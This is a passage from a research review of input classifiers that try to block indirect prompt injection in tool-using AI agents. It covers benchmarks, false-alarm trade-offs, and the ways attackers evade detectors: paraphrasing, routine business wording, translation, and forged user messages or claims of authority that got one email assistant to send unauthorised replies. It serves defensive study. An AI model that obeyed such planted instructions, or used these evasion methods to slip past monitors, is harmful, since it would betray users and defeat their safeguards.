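# Input classifiers against prompt injection in AI agents: the arms race with attackers and what a low attack success rate shows

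## How agents are attacked through what they read, and how input classifiers try to stop it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email, paying bills, searching files or running code. Much of the text it reads comes from other people, and an attacker may have written some of it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in content the agent reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. A common defense is an input classifier, a model or rule that scores incoming text as attack or benign before the agent acts on it. Developers also call these classifiers detectors, filters or guard models.

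Published tests of these classifiers sometimes show almost no attacks getting through. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this result is, because attackers can rewrite the text that the classifier judges. Much of the disagreement stems from details of how agents run and what counts as a successful attack.

### The agent loop

Most tool-using agents run the same loop, which Ma, Li and colleagues describe in *AutoDojo* (2026). The user makes a request in ordinary language. The model reasons about it and issues a tool call, a structured command with a tool's name and arguments. Conventional software around the model executes the call and returns the result as text. The model reads the result, then either makes another call or gives a final answer.

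*AI Security Lecture 4* (Popa, 2026), from a Berkeley security course, gives an example of an attack through email. A user asks an agent to summarize the new messages in an inbox. The agent has access to an email tool, a payment tool, a document store and the user's smart home. It calls the email tool and gets back, say, ten messages. Nine are ordinary, but in the tenth an attacker tells the agent to set its instructions aside and pay the sender $1,000.

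The model receives the tenth message as text, in the same stream as the user's request. If it treats the message as material to summarize, the user gets a line about an odd email, but if it follows the message as an instruction, its next tool call makes a payment. The attacker needed only an email address, not a password or access to the user's machine.

Prompt injection works because language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, a limitation noted in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Ma and colleagues therefore trust the user, the model and the software that runs the tools, but distrust everything the tools return. For example, an agent cannot tell from a hotel review alone whether an honest guest or an attacker wrote it.

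Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and catalogued the ways to deliver it. An attacker can put the text where an assistant will find it, such as on a web page that a search will turn up or in a code repository that a programming assistant will consult. An attacker can also send it, as in the mailbox example. They found that instructions on a web page changed the behavior of the Bing Chat assistant in Microsoft's browser even when human readers couldn't see them. They also described an email assistant that reads a malicious message and then mails copies of it to other people, spreading it like a computer worm.

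People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as the software developer Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and types prompts to get a model past its safety training, for example to obtain an answer it would normally refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and may never see the injected text. (A user can also type an injection directly to override the instructions of the application's developer, but that case matters less for agents that read other people's mail.) Someone attempting a jailbreak also sees each refusal and can try again at once, whereas someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox usually learns only of the successes, for instance by receiving money.

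### How a classifier is built and run

The released classifiers that appear repeatedly in this research are Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the academic model PIGuard, Google Cloud's hosted service Model Armor, and a classifier from the security company Protect AI (usually written ProtectAI).

Li and Liu (2024) built PIGuard, originally called *InjecGuard*, entirely from open data. They gathered 20 public datasets of ordinary text and known injection attacks. Because attacks in some formats, such as spreadsheet files, were rare, they had a language model write 435 more examples across 17 formats, including emails, web pages and log files. The final collection held 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 attacks. They then trained DeBERTa, a small language model suited to labeling text, on this collection to predict whether a text is benign or an attack.

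Prompt Guard 2 was trained in a similar way. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* model card lists open datasets, synthetic attacks and material from attempts to beat earlier versions of the classifier. Popa describes a prompted classifier, which needs no training run. A general language model, perhaps a half or a quarter the size of the agent's own, is instructed to say whether a text contains an injection.

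Input classifiers sold for the same job can detect somewhat different things, because their developers define attacks differently. Meta labels text "malicious" if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether by injection or jailbreak, and even if it would do no harm. Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* does not detect jailbreaks, according to its model card.

A trained classifier takes a piece of text and returns a score *p* between 0 and 1, which users interpret as the probability that the text is an attack. The developer picks a threshold *t*, and the system blocks the text if *p* ≥ *t* and otherwise passes it to the agent. In the examples on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and a blatant demand to disregard instructions scores 1.000. Prompt Guard 2 handles at most 512 tokens at a time (a token is about four characters), so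 Meta advises developers to split long emails or documents into segments and score each one. Much of the appeal of classifiers is their speed. On a data-center graphics chip, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 scores a segment in about 92 milliseconds and the smaller version in about 19.

The classifier misses an attack (a false negative) when the attack scores below *t*, and it raises a false alarm (a false positive) when a benign text scores at or above *t*. The false positive rate is the share of benign texts that the classifier blocks. Raising *t* leads to fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. No setting removes both errors unless every attack scores higher than every benign text.

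Developers generally choose the threshold *t* based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) shows the usual procedure, which is to score a large set of benign texts and set *t* so that 99% of them fall below it. This gives a false positive rate of 1% on text of that kind. The detection rate is then the share of attacks that score above *t*. Meta reports a detection rate of 97.5% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on a private English test set. That model's predecessor detected 21.2% at the same false positive rate. Yet the two models have similar AUCs, 0.998 for the new one and 0.987 for the old one. AUC is a common summary score equal to the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text. A classifier can therefore have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a threshold a business would accept.

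A 1% false-alarm rate adds up when an agent reads many texts. If it reads twenty during a task, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%. Attacks are also rare, so false alarms can outnumber the attacks caught. If an assistant reads 10,000 benign messages and 10 malicious ones, a classifier with Meta's reported figures would catch nearly all of the malicious messages but also block about 100 benign ones. Protect AI reports that its classifier was 95.25% accurate on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used in training, compared with 99.93% on its own evaluation set. The accompanying figures imply that the classifier flagged roughly 9% of the benign prompts among the 20,000.

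This is why vendors let customers adjust the threshold. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes three settings. The strictest flags text that seems even slightly suspicious, and Google Cloud warns that it can produce false positives. For prompt injection, Google Cloud suggests starting with the middle setting, or with the most permissive one in products such as its Gemini Enterprise assistant. Customers can also have Model Armor record suspicious text without blocking it, so they can count false alarms before they turn on blocking.

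### Three families of defense

Input classifiers are one of three families into which Ma and colleagues sort the defenses, according to where each intervenes in the agent loop.

Prompt-level defenses let untrusted text through and try to help the model treat it as data. A developer might put special markers around everything a tool returns, or repeat the user's request after it. Training a model to prioritize the user's and developer's messages over tool results takes the same approach. Input classifiers act earlier and try to keep malicious text from reaching the model. Most block or drop the whole text if it looks suspect, but some remove only the suspect passage and pass on the rest.

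An action-constraining defense limits what the agent is allowed to do, regardless of what it reads. In the mailbox example, a developer could disable the payment tool for tasks that only require a summary. The model would still read the planted email and might try to follow its instructions, but it could not make a payment.

These categories overlap a little, and other authors divide defenses differently. Popa separates defenses that rely on a model's reasoning from those that the surrounding system enforces, which puts classifiers and model training in the same group. That is arguably the distinction that matters for judging classifiers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), takes a similar view. It calls language-model systems "inherently confusable" and urges designers to concentrate on deterministic limits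 to a system's actions rather than only on keeping malicious content out.

Few makers of classifiers propose relying on a classifier alone. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Prompt Guard 2 as one component of a larger Meta system, alongside a second monitor that checks whether the agent's reasoning and actions still serve the user's goal. It is still fair to ask how much such a system can rely on its classifier, and the usual evidence comes from a benchmark.

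### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs built AgentDojo, now a standard benchmark for testing agents under attack. The US AI Safety Institute extended it for a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page. The benchmark simulates a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each setting has working tools and made-up data.

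Each test case combines a user task with an injection task. The user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attack text goes into places where an outsider could plausibly write, like the body of an email or the text of a web page. The benchmark also records which tools each user task requires, so that the attack text is placed in something the agent will read. The original release had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports over 900 pairings.

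Short programs score each run by inspecting the simulated world after the agent has finished, checking, for example, whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over asking another language model to grade the run because an injection that can hijack the agent might hijack the grader too.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Three successes in 629 attempts, for example, give an ASR of about 0.5%. Interpreting an ASR requires the undefended baseline, which is the same agent's ASR on the same attacks without the defense. It also requires utility, the share of legitimate user tasks the agent still completes with the defense in place, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an ASR of zero.

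The original AgentDojo experiments show why utility should be reported alongside the ASR. Debenedetti and colleagues added the Protect AI classifier to an agent running on GPT-4o, then a leading model, and aborted the run whenever the classifier flagged a tool's output. The ASR fell from around half of all cases to about 8%, but the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 50% to 21%. Some of that loss comes from correct alarms, because aborting the run leaves the user's task unfinished. But they also found that the classifier raised too many false alarms when there was no attack.

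Prompt Guard 2 did better in this respect. When Chennabasappa and colleagues ran it over recorded AgentDojo runs from ten language models, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 7.5%, while utility fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. Because the runs were recorded, the attack texts existed before the classifier saw them, and attackers had no chance to respond to it.

### What the attacker knows

A static attack is a fixed text, usually from a published benchmark, that does not change in response to the defense. The attack most often used with AgentDojo is static. It is a note that poses as a message from the user and asks the agent to do something else first. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defense or revises after seeing how the defended system behaves. According to Popa, adaptive testing usually starts with static examples, which an automated process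 keeps altering to find versions that work better.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed the AgentDojo benchmark so that others could add attacks aimed at specific defenses rather than rely on a fixed set. They warned in 2024 that it is very easy to build a weak defense that stops any particular attack. According to Ma and colleagues, most later evaluations still used the attack texts supplied with the benchmark. Adaptive attacks have since broken many published defenses.

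Testers choose how strong an attacker to test against and record that choice in a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can spend. Ma and colleagues assume a fairly modest attacker who wants the agent to take one specific action, can write to at least one place the agent will read, and can pay to use a leading language model to help draft the text. This attacker does not know which defense is running, or whether there is one, and sees only whether an attempt succeeded.

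Security engineers have traditionally assumed that attackers know how a defense works and that it should hold anyway. This is the general form of Kerckhoffs's principle. In an 1883 essay on military ciphers, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system apart from the key. His reasoning was practical, since designs leak and are much harder to replace than keys.

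Input classifiers don't fit this principle well because they have no obvious counterpart to the key. Someone who has a copy of the classifier can compute *p* for any draft of an attack, in private and as often as they like, before sending anything. Anyone can download three of the four classifiers discussed here (Meta's, Protect AI's and PIGuard). Model Armor stays on Google's servers, but it gives customers a detailed report of which filters a text triggered, and an attacker can be a customer. Meta's model card for Prompt Guard 2 lists vulnerability to adaptive attacks as the first limitation.

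## What classifiers learn: the wording of known attacks

The labels in a classifier's training data mark each text as an attack or benign but don't explain why, so the classifier can use anything that differs between the two groups. Known attacks have a lot in common besides their purpose. Many contain a stock demand to ignore earlier instructions, mention system prompts, or come at the end of a longer text. A classifier that relies on these features will do well on similar attacks, but it will miss attacks written differently and block harmless text that has the same features.

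### When a surface feature is enough

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the problem formally. Let *x* be a text and *z* its label. Training minimizes the average error in predicting *z* from *x*. Let *φ*(*x*) be a surface feature, such as whether the text contains a certain word. Trouble arises when

*I*(*φ*(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*)

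where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the feature predicts the label much better than intent does, training can succeed on the feature alone. The result is a rule that rejects any text with the feature, harmful or not.

Taken literally, this condition is too strong. If people labeled the texts by intent, no surface feature can predict the label better than intent does. But a classifier can learn a surface feature instead if it predicts the label almost as well and is easier to learn. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 attacks in a training set contain a stock phrase, and only 10 of 1,000 benign texts do. A rule that looks for the phrase gets 97% of the labels right without using intent. Because the rule checks only for the phrase, it misses every attack that omits it and blocks every benign text that contains it, such as a colleague's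 email quoting the phrase as a warning.

Public training data contains many such features. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. The AUC was 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. The datasets have recognizable styles, and a separate classifier identified a text's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Since many of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign text, recognizing the source often reveals whether a text is an attack.

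Fomin also looked at the 50 most influential features in two of the classifiers. Between 28% and 44% of them lost at least half their weight when a particular dataset was left out of training. But deleting these features from one classifier barely changed its AUC, apparently because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that they cause the gap.

### Tests on harmless text

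Li and colleagues tested their hypothesis by varying the surface features of texts that were all harmless. They studied standalone classifiers, including Protect AI's and Prompt Guard 2, and language models fine-tuned to resist injection. The fine-tuned models were versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ or SecAlign, which teach a model to ignore instructions in the part of a prompt reserved for data. The results for the two groups differed a good deal.

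The position test covered only the fine-tuned models. Attack datasets often place the injected instruction after legitimate text, so a model trained on them might learn to treat whatever comes later as an attack. To test this, Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. For Mistral with SecAlign, the figures were 1.1% and 89.6%. With five questions in a prompt, an undefended Mistral model answered each at about the same rate, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

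Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. Li and colleagues counted any response without a recognizable answer as a refusal, so their refusals include muddled answers. The Llama prompts also put the second question in the section reserved for data, where StruQ and SecAlign train the model to ignore instructions, so skipping it was arguably correct. The Mistral result is better evidence of a learned bias because those prompts put both questions in the user's message.

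Standalone classifiers reacted most strongly to trigger words, which are words typical of attacks. The test used 113 harmless prompts from NotInject, a dataset in which Li and Liu put such words into ordinary requests. Lakera Guard, a commercial classifier, blocked 58.5% of these prompts, compared with 9.1% of a standard benign set. The headline finding that trigger words raise false refusals by as much as 50 percentage points comes from this comparison. But the two sets contain different prompts, so they may differ in more than their trigger words.

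Removing the trigger words from the same 113 prompts cut Protect AI's false alarm rate from 53.9% to 23.8% and Prompt Guard 2's from 11.5% to 1.7%. Lakera Guard's fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so most of its false alarms had some other cause. None of the fine-tuned models, which had to classify each prompt as an injection or not, flagged more than 16% of the prompts, even with the trigger words in place.

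The evidence on unfamiliar topics is the weakest. Li and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on three exam benchmarks that cover subjects far from those in the attack data. The largest drop in average accuracy was 18.8 points, from 31.6% to 12.8%, although they report drops of up to 40% in the abstract. Without a comparison on familiar topics, it's hard to tell whether the new subjects caused the drop or fine-tuning made the models worse at exams in general.

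Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested more directly how topic affects standalone classifiers. A classifier built on the small language model DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial vocabulary but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming vocabulary. A simpler classifier based on word counts caught 92% of the programming attacks, but it blocked 25% of benign legal texts, compared with about 1% or less of benign texts in the other three fields.

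### Blocking questions about security

Shire and Kim focused on false alarms. They trained three classifiers on about 27,000 prompts, and the best was a version of DeBERTa, the model PIGuard is built on. On new prompts from the same sources, it had an F1 score of 0.988. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

The same classifier blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim picked from public collections because the prompts touched on security, instructions or the behavior of language models. This set was a stress test, so the 31% is not an estimate for normal traffic. The classifier blocked only 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts. But an agent that serves a security team or a software help desk would read a lot of text like the stress-test prompts.

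A different threshold would not help much. Shire and Kim combined these 872 public prompts with 600 harder ones they wrote themselves. In one training run, 63% of the combined set scored 0.1 or less, 32% scored 0.9 or more, and only about 5% fell in between. Across all thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false positive rate on the public prompts was still about 23%.

The word-count classifier shows where such errors can come from, because anyone can see the weight it gives each word. Its heavily weighted words include "disregard," "directives," "hidden" and "system." It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Shire and Kim hypothesize that the neural classifiers rely on similar cues.

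The classifiers blocked harmless prompts more often when their format was changed. Shire and Kim took some of the security-related prompts and wrapped them in a data format, padded them with other text, or added a line resembling a system message at the start. The DeBERTa classifier blocked 81% of these altered prompts, compared with 38% of the full set of unaltered prompts. Protect AI's rate rose from 22% to 45% and Prompt Guard 2's from 15% to 33%. The system-message line caused the most false alarms, though a careful human reader might also find a prompt with such a line suspicious.

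### Confident misses

Biswas measured both kinds of error with the threshold held fixed. He set each classifier's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary prompts from a public dataset, then carried it unchanged to five test sets. They contained:

- direct injections, from the dataset that supplied the threshold
- jailbreaks
- documents with harmful material injected, such as scams
- documents with an injected instruction that hijacks the output, for example by making the model reply in code or another language
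- harmless NotInject prompts

The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 1% of jailbreaks, the lowest miss rate, but 69% of hijacks. Protect AI's classifier also missed 69% of hijacks, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%, the highest miss rate. Even on the dataset used to set the threshold, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 53% of attacks, compared with 2.5% on Meta's private test.

Protect AI's classifier let 69% of hijacks through, and at the same setting it blocked 46% of the harmless NotInject prompts and 40% of clean documents. Biswas also reset the thresholds so that each classifier flagged 1% of the clean documents. All three classifiers then missed at least 96% of hijacks.

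These document tests are limited because the documents came from a single benchmark and had a median length of only 19 tokens. But Fomin found a similar weakness on a larger collection, where Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of indirect injections and Protect AI's classifier caught 8%.

The classifiers gave the attacks they missed scores close to zero. Biswas calls the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks "severity," and it was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. This is partly because the thresholds were low. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so every attack it missed must have scored below that. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks scored well below the thresholds, at roughly 0.001 to 0.007 on average. A system that sent only borderline scores to a human reviewer would therefore not have caught them. Against two small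 language models, the missed attacks succeeded about as often as the caught ones, roughly 40% of the time.

A standard check on the scores can hide all this. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 10% of the texts it scores near 0.1 are attacks. To check, testers sort texts into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its actual share of attacks. The pooled calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of texts *n_b* in each bin *b* out of *N* in total:

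Σ_b (*n_b* / *N*) × |average score in *b* − share of attacks in *b*|

The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a pooled error of 0.062 on a test with 60 documents containing harmful injections and 778 clean ones. A useless classifier that gave every document a score of 0 would have an error of only 0.072, because all 838 documents would fall in one bin, where the average score is 0 and the share of attacks is 60/838. Biswas proves that *m* confidently missed attacks among *N* texts can add at most *m*/*N* to the pooled error, so their effect shrinks as the number of benign texts grows. In an inbox with 10,000 benign messages and 10 attacks, the useless classifier would have an error of about 0.001.

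On the 60 attacks alone, Prompt Guard 2's error was 0.907. Every attack should score 1, so their average score was just 0.093. The classifier still caught 78% of them because its threshold was only 0.004. With an average that low, it would have caught at most 19% at the common default threshold of 0.5.

Biswas then tested the effects of an instruction's wording and placement separately. Some instructions had harmful wording, while others had benign wording but would still hijack the output. Each instruction appeared alone or inside an ordinary document. The table gives the average scores.

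| Classifier | Benign wording, alone | Benign wording, in document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction becomes an indirect injection when it is placed inside a document, so a classifier that recognized injection itself should score it higher there than when it stands alone. Only one score rose, and only from 0.001 to 0.005. Biswas concludes that the classifiers respond to harmful content. The results for the larger Prompt Guard 2 fit this conclusion, since it scored harmful wording much higher than benign wording both inside a document and alone. The results for Protect AI's classifier fit less well, because it gave its highest score to benign-worded instructions standing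 alone.

Protect AI's classifier seems to react to a bare command but miss it in normal prose. In a follow-up test, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of filler. The classifier's average score was 0.600 when the filler was meaningless padding and 0.007 when it was a coherent document.

### How attackers use fixed phrasing

The simplest way to evade a classifier that detects phrasing is to reword the attack. Biswas had a language model write four paraphrases of each of 91 injections, in the style of ordinary document text, and kept the one the classifier scored lowest. Prompt Guard 2's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, and Protect AI's from 65% to 87%. The softer wording also made the attacks less likely to work on the target model.

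An attacker can go further and write the request as routine business text. An agent that handles invoices regularly reads about payments, and a request phrased as one more step in a procedure contains none of the stock phrases of known attacks. The surrounding document can also lower a classifier's score, as it did with Protect AI's. Some of these requests are attacks only because of who is making them and why, which the wording cannot reveal.

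Attackers can also change the language. There is less evidence on this, and most of it concerns jailbreaks. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) cites earlier work that found Prompt Guard 2's predecessor less effective on translated queries. In *SEALGuard* (2025), Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard stopped 59% of unsafe English prompts but only 41% of jailbreaks written in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. The second set differed in technique as well as language, so translation may account for only part of the drop.

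The format of a page also affects whether detectors catch an injection. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections mostly from live websites and tested detectors on the same pages in several formats. Converting a page to Markdown, a plain-text format, kept the whole injection, but the share of attacks caught fell by 4 percentage points for explicit demands to ignore earlier instructions and by 14 to 16 points for some subtler types, such as attempts to give the agent a new role.

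Attackers may gain less from disguising the letters, for example with look-alike or invisible characters. The three classifiers that Shire and Kim trained caught at least 96% of attacks disguised this way. But their training data included the same kinds of disguise, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds.

Sensitivity to wording can occasionally help the defender. Biswas took about 210 malicious texts and added to each a sentence telling the classifier that the content was safe. Protect AI's classifier and Prompt Guard 2 each caught over 100 attacks that it had missed without the sentence, presumably because the sentence resembled known attacks. The sentence partly misled a general language model prompted to act as a classifier, which missed 31 attacks that it had caught before and caught 10 that it had missed.

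### Whether better training data helps

One remedy is to add training examples that break the link between wording and label. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts full of security language and retrained their classifiers. The DeBERTa classifier's false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. The classifier had apparently learned the style of the new examples. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no clear difference. Shire and Kim didn't try adding examples from the public collections.

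Chen and colleagues went further by building 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. A classifier trained on such pairs can't rely on a page's topic or layout, because both versions share them. On the HTML code of unseen pairs, their small classifier had an F1 score of 0.98 and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. The best general model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had an F1 score of 0.92 and wrongly flagged 14%. Matched pairs therefore seem to remove some of the shortcuts.

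They don't remove shortcuts in the wording of the attacks, and the collection method probably favors attacks that are easy to recognize. The live pages came from a browser agent, where an existing classifier or a list of telltale text patterns had flagged them as suspicious. Chen and colleagues then asked three language models, twice each, whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page only if at least four of the six answers were yes. An attack that most of the models failed to recognize therefore could not have entered the training set or the test. About 96% of the remaining injections were explicit in style.

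## Whether an attack can be recognised from its text at all

Many of the errors described so far stem from training data, and better data might fix some of them. But some attacks may leave nothing in their text for a classifier to find. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of the department has approved it. Suppose an agent that handles expenses receives two identical copies of this email at different times. It should pay the first refund because the department head really did approve it, but not the second, because a fraudster invented the approval. A classifier that sees only the text of the emails could not tell which one is fraudulent.

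### The least possible error

Suppose a classifier passes the refund email with probability *p*. If the email is forged, the classifier wrongly passes it with probability *p*, and if it is genuine, the classifier wrongly blocks it with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so the classifier can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely.

Now let *q* be the chance that an email with this text is a forgery. The overall chance of an error is

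*q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)

This is a straight line in *p*, so its lowest point is at one end. Always passing the email gives an error of *q*, and always blocking it gives 1 − *q*. No rule can have an error below min(*q*, 1 − *q*).

A classifier can have a low error rate and still stop no attacks. Let *q* be the share of emails with this text that are forgeries. If *q* is 2%, the rule with the fewest errors passes every such email and is right 98% of the time. But if paying a forged claim loses $1,000 and delaying a genuine one costs $10, blocking them all is cheaper whenever *q* is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. At 2%, the classifier should therefore block every such email, even though 98 in 100 are genuine.

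Most texts are much less ambiguous. The lowest possible error rate for a stream of mail is the average of min(*q*, 1 − *q*) over its emails. An invitation to lunch has a *q* near 0 and a crude demand to ignore earlier instructions has a *q* near 1, so both add almost nothing to the average. The unavoidable errors come from texts that honest people and attackers both have reason to write. Such texts may be rare in ordinary mail, but attackers choose what they send and can send only these.

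OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting a well-developed attack to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is an ordinary-looking email about a company restructuring, which claims that the reader's assistant has full authorization to process employee records. The attack worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI says input classifiers don't usually catch such attacks, but it gives no detection rates.

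### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain what the text leaves out by using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. According to the theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting as well as on the information itself. A patient's diagnosis may properly go to a specialist but not to an employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from disclosures to an agent's actions:

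- the sender, who made the request
- the receiver, who gets the result of the action
- the subject, whose data or interests are at stake
- the information type, which for an agent includes the action requested
- the transmission principle, the condition that permits the flow, such as consent or approval

In the refund example, the sender is the person claiming the money, the receiver is whoever owns the bank account, and the subject is the department that pays. The requested action is a payment, and the transmission principle is the department head's approval. An agent can read the requested action in the email, but the email's claims about who sent it and whether anyone approved the payment may be false.

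On this view, a typical injection supplies a false value for a parameter, and the action would be appropriate if that value were true. For example, text posing as a system message gives a false sender, and an invented approval gives a false transmission principle. An attacker can also try to change the agent's judgment of what is legitimate without falsifying any parameter, for example by warning that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today.

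### Tests on classifiers and agents

To test classifiers on false claims of authority, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one version, the clause claims that the user's email assistant already has permission to act, for instance under a company policy. In the other, the clause is neutral, for instance saying that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the stock phrases of known attacks, and the researchers told the model to mention the assistant in both so that classifiers could not use that word alone to tell them apart.

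Meta's classifiers could hardly tell the two versions apart. Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.59 and its predecessor had 0.43, while random guessing would give 0.5.

This is weaker evidence that detection is impossible than it might seem. The emails in a pair have different texts, so a classifier trained on such pairs could probably learn to pick out claims of authority. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to find explicit attempts to override instructions, which these emails do not contain. But a retrained classifier would presumably be as likely to flag true claims of authority as false ones, since the wording does not distinguish them.

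Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how convincing an attacker could make such claims. They used an email assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for something like a summary. The same model played the attacker and wrote an email meant to trigger an unauthorized reply. A judge model scored the assistant's response from 1 to 10 and explained what the assistant had believed, and the attacker then revised its email. Each of 150 scenarios had three separate runs of up to 15 emails, and a single unauthorized reply counted as success. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails from the paired dataset.

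Much of this gain came before the attacker received any feedback, since its first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt and had instructions describing which sources such an assistant tends to trust. Its most common tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user. In one scenario, the assistant identified the original email as an injection but mistook the forged permission in the revised version for the user's own words. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

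Persuasion without invented permissions was less reliable. It rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate reached 79.0% on GPT-5.2, but some of the successful emails contained invented permissions, which the test's rules prohibited.

The assistant in these tests had no input classifier, so the 96.7% measures how easily false context misleads an agent, not how often attacks get past a detector. An assistant that took permission only from the user's current request would have refused all the forgeries, but it would also have ignored any standing permission the user had really given.

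### What the proof assumes

The proof in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's appendix generalizes the refund example. Let *V* stand for the checks that an agent can run, such as looking up a record or verifying a signature. In a state of the world *w*, the agent's observation *O*(*w*) consists of the evidence it has verified with *V* and the claims it has not. It includes the agent's memory and the history of the conversation. Suppose there are two states, *w*⁺ and *w*⁻, with these properties:

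- An action *a* is appropriate in *w*⁺ and inappropriate in *w*⁻.
- An attacker could bring about the unverified claims in *w*⁻ by changing only inputs that the attacker controls.
- The agent observes the same thing in both states, so *O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻).

Let π be the probability that the agent takes action *a* after a given observation. Since the observations are identical, so are the probabilities, and therefore

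π(*O*(*w*⁻)) + [1 − π(*O*(*w*⁺))] = 1

The first term is the chance that the agent carries out the attack, and the second is the chance that it blocks the appropriate action. At least one of them must be 1/2 or more. If the agent always responds to the same observation in the same way, one of them is 1.

The proof is simple algebra, but it assumes that such a pair of states exists. Whether one exists in practice depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control, and which norm decides what is appropriate. If a trusted check correctly shows whether the department head approved the refund, the observations differ and the theorem does not apply to that pair.

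It follows as a corollary that if every available set of checks leaves at least one such pair, no choice of checks avoids the trade-off entirely. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that this situation will become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can keep inventing new contexts and each check covers only some of them. This forecast is plausible, but the "may always" in their title rests on it rather than on the proof.

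A classifier that reads only the incoming email observes less than the agent in the theorem, so it can distinguish fewer pairs of states.

### Whether a model can keep instructions and data apart

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) base another impossibility argument on how language models represent text. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The same token gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer's instructions or an attacker's email. They ask whether such a model can guarantee that its control decisions, such as refusing a request or calling a tool, depend only on what untrusted text means. With that guarantee, disguising the letters or adding meaningless characters would not change those decisions.

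They argue that it cannot, in three steps:

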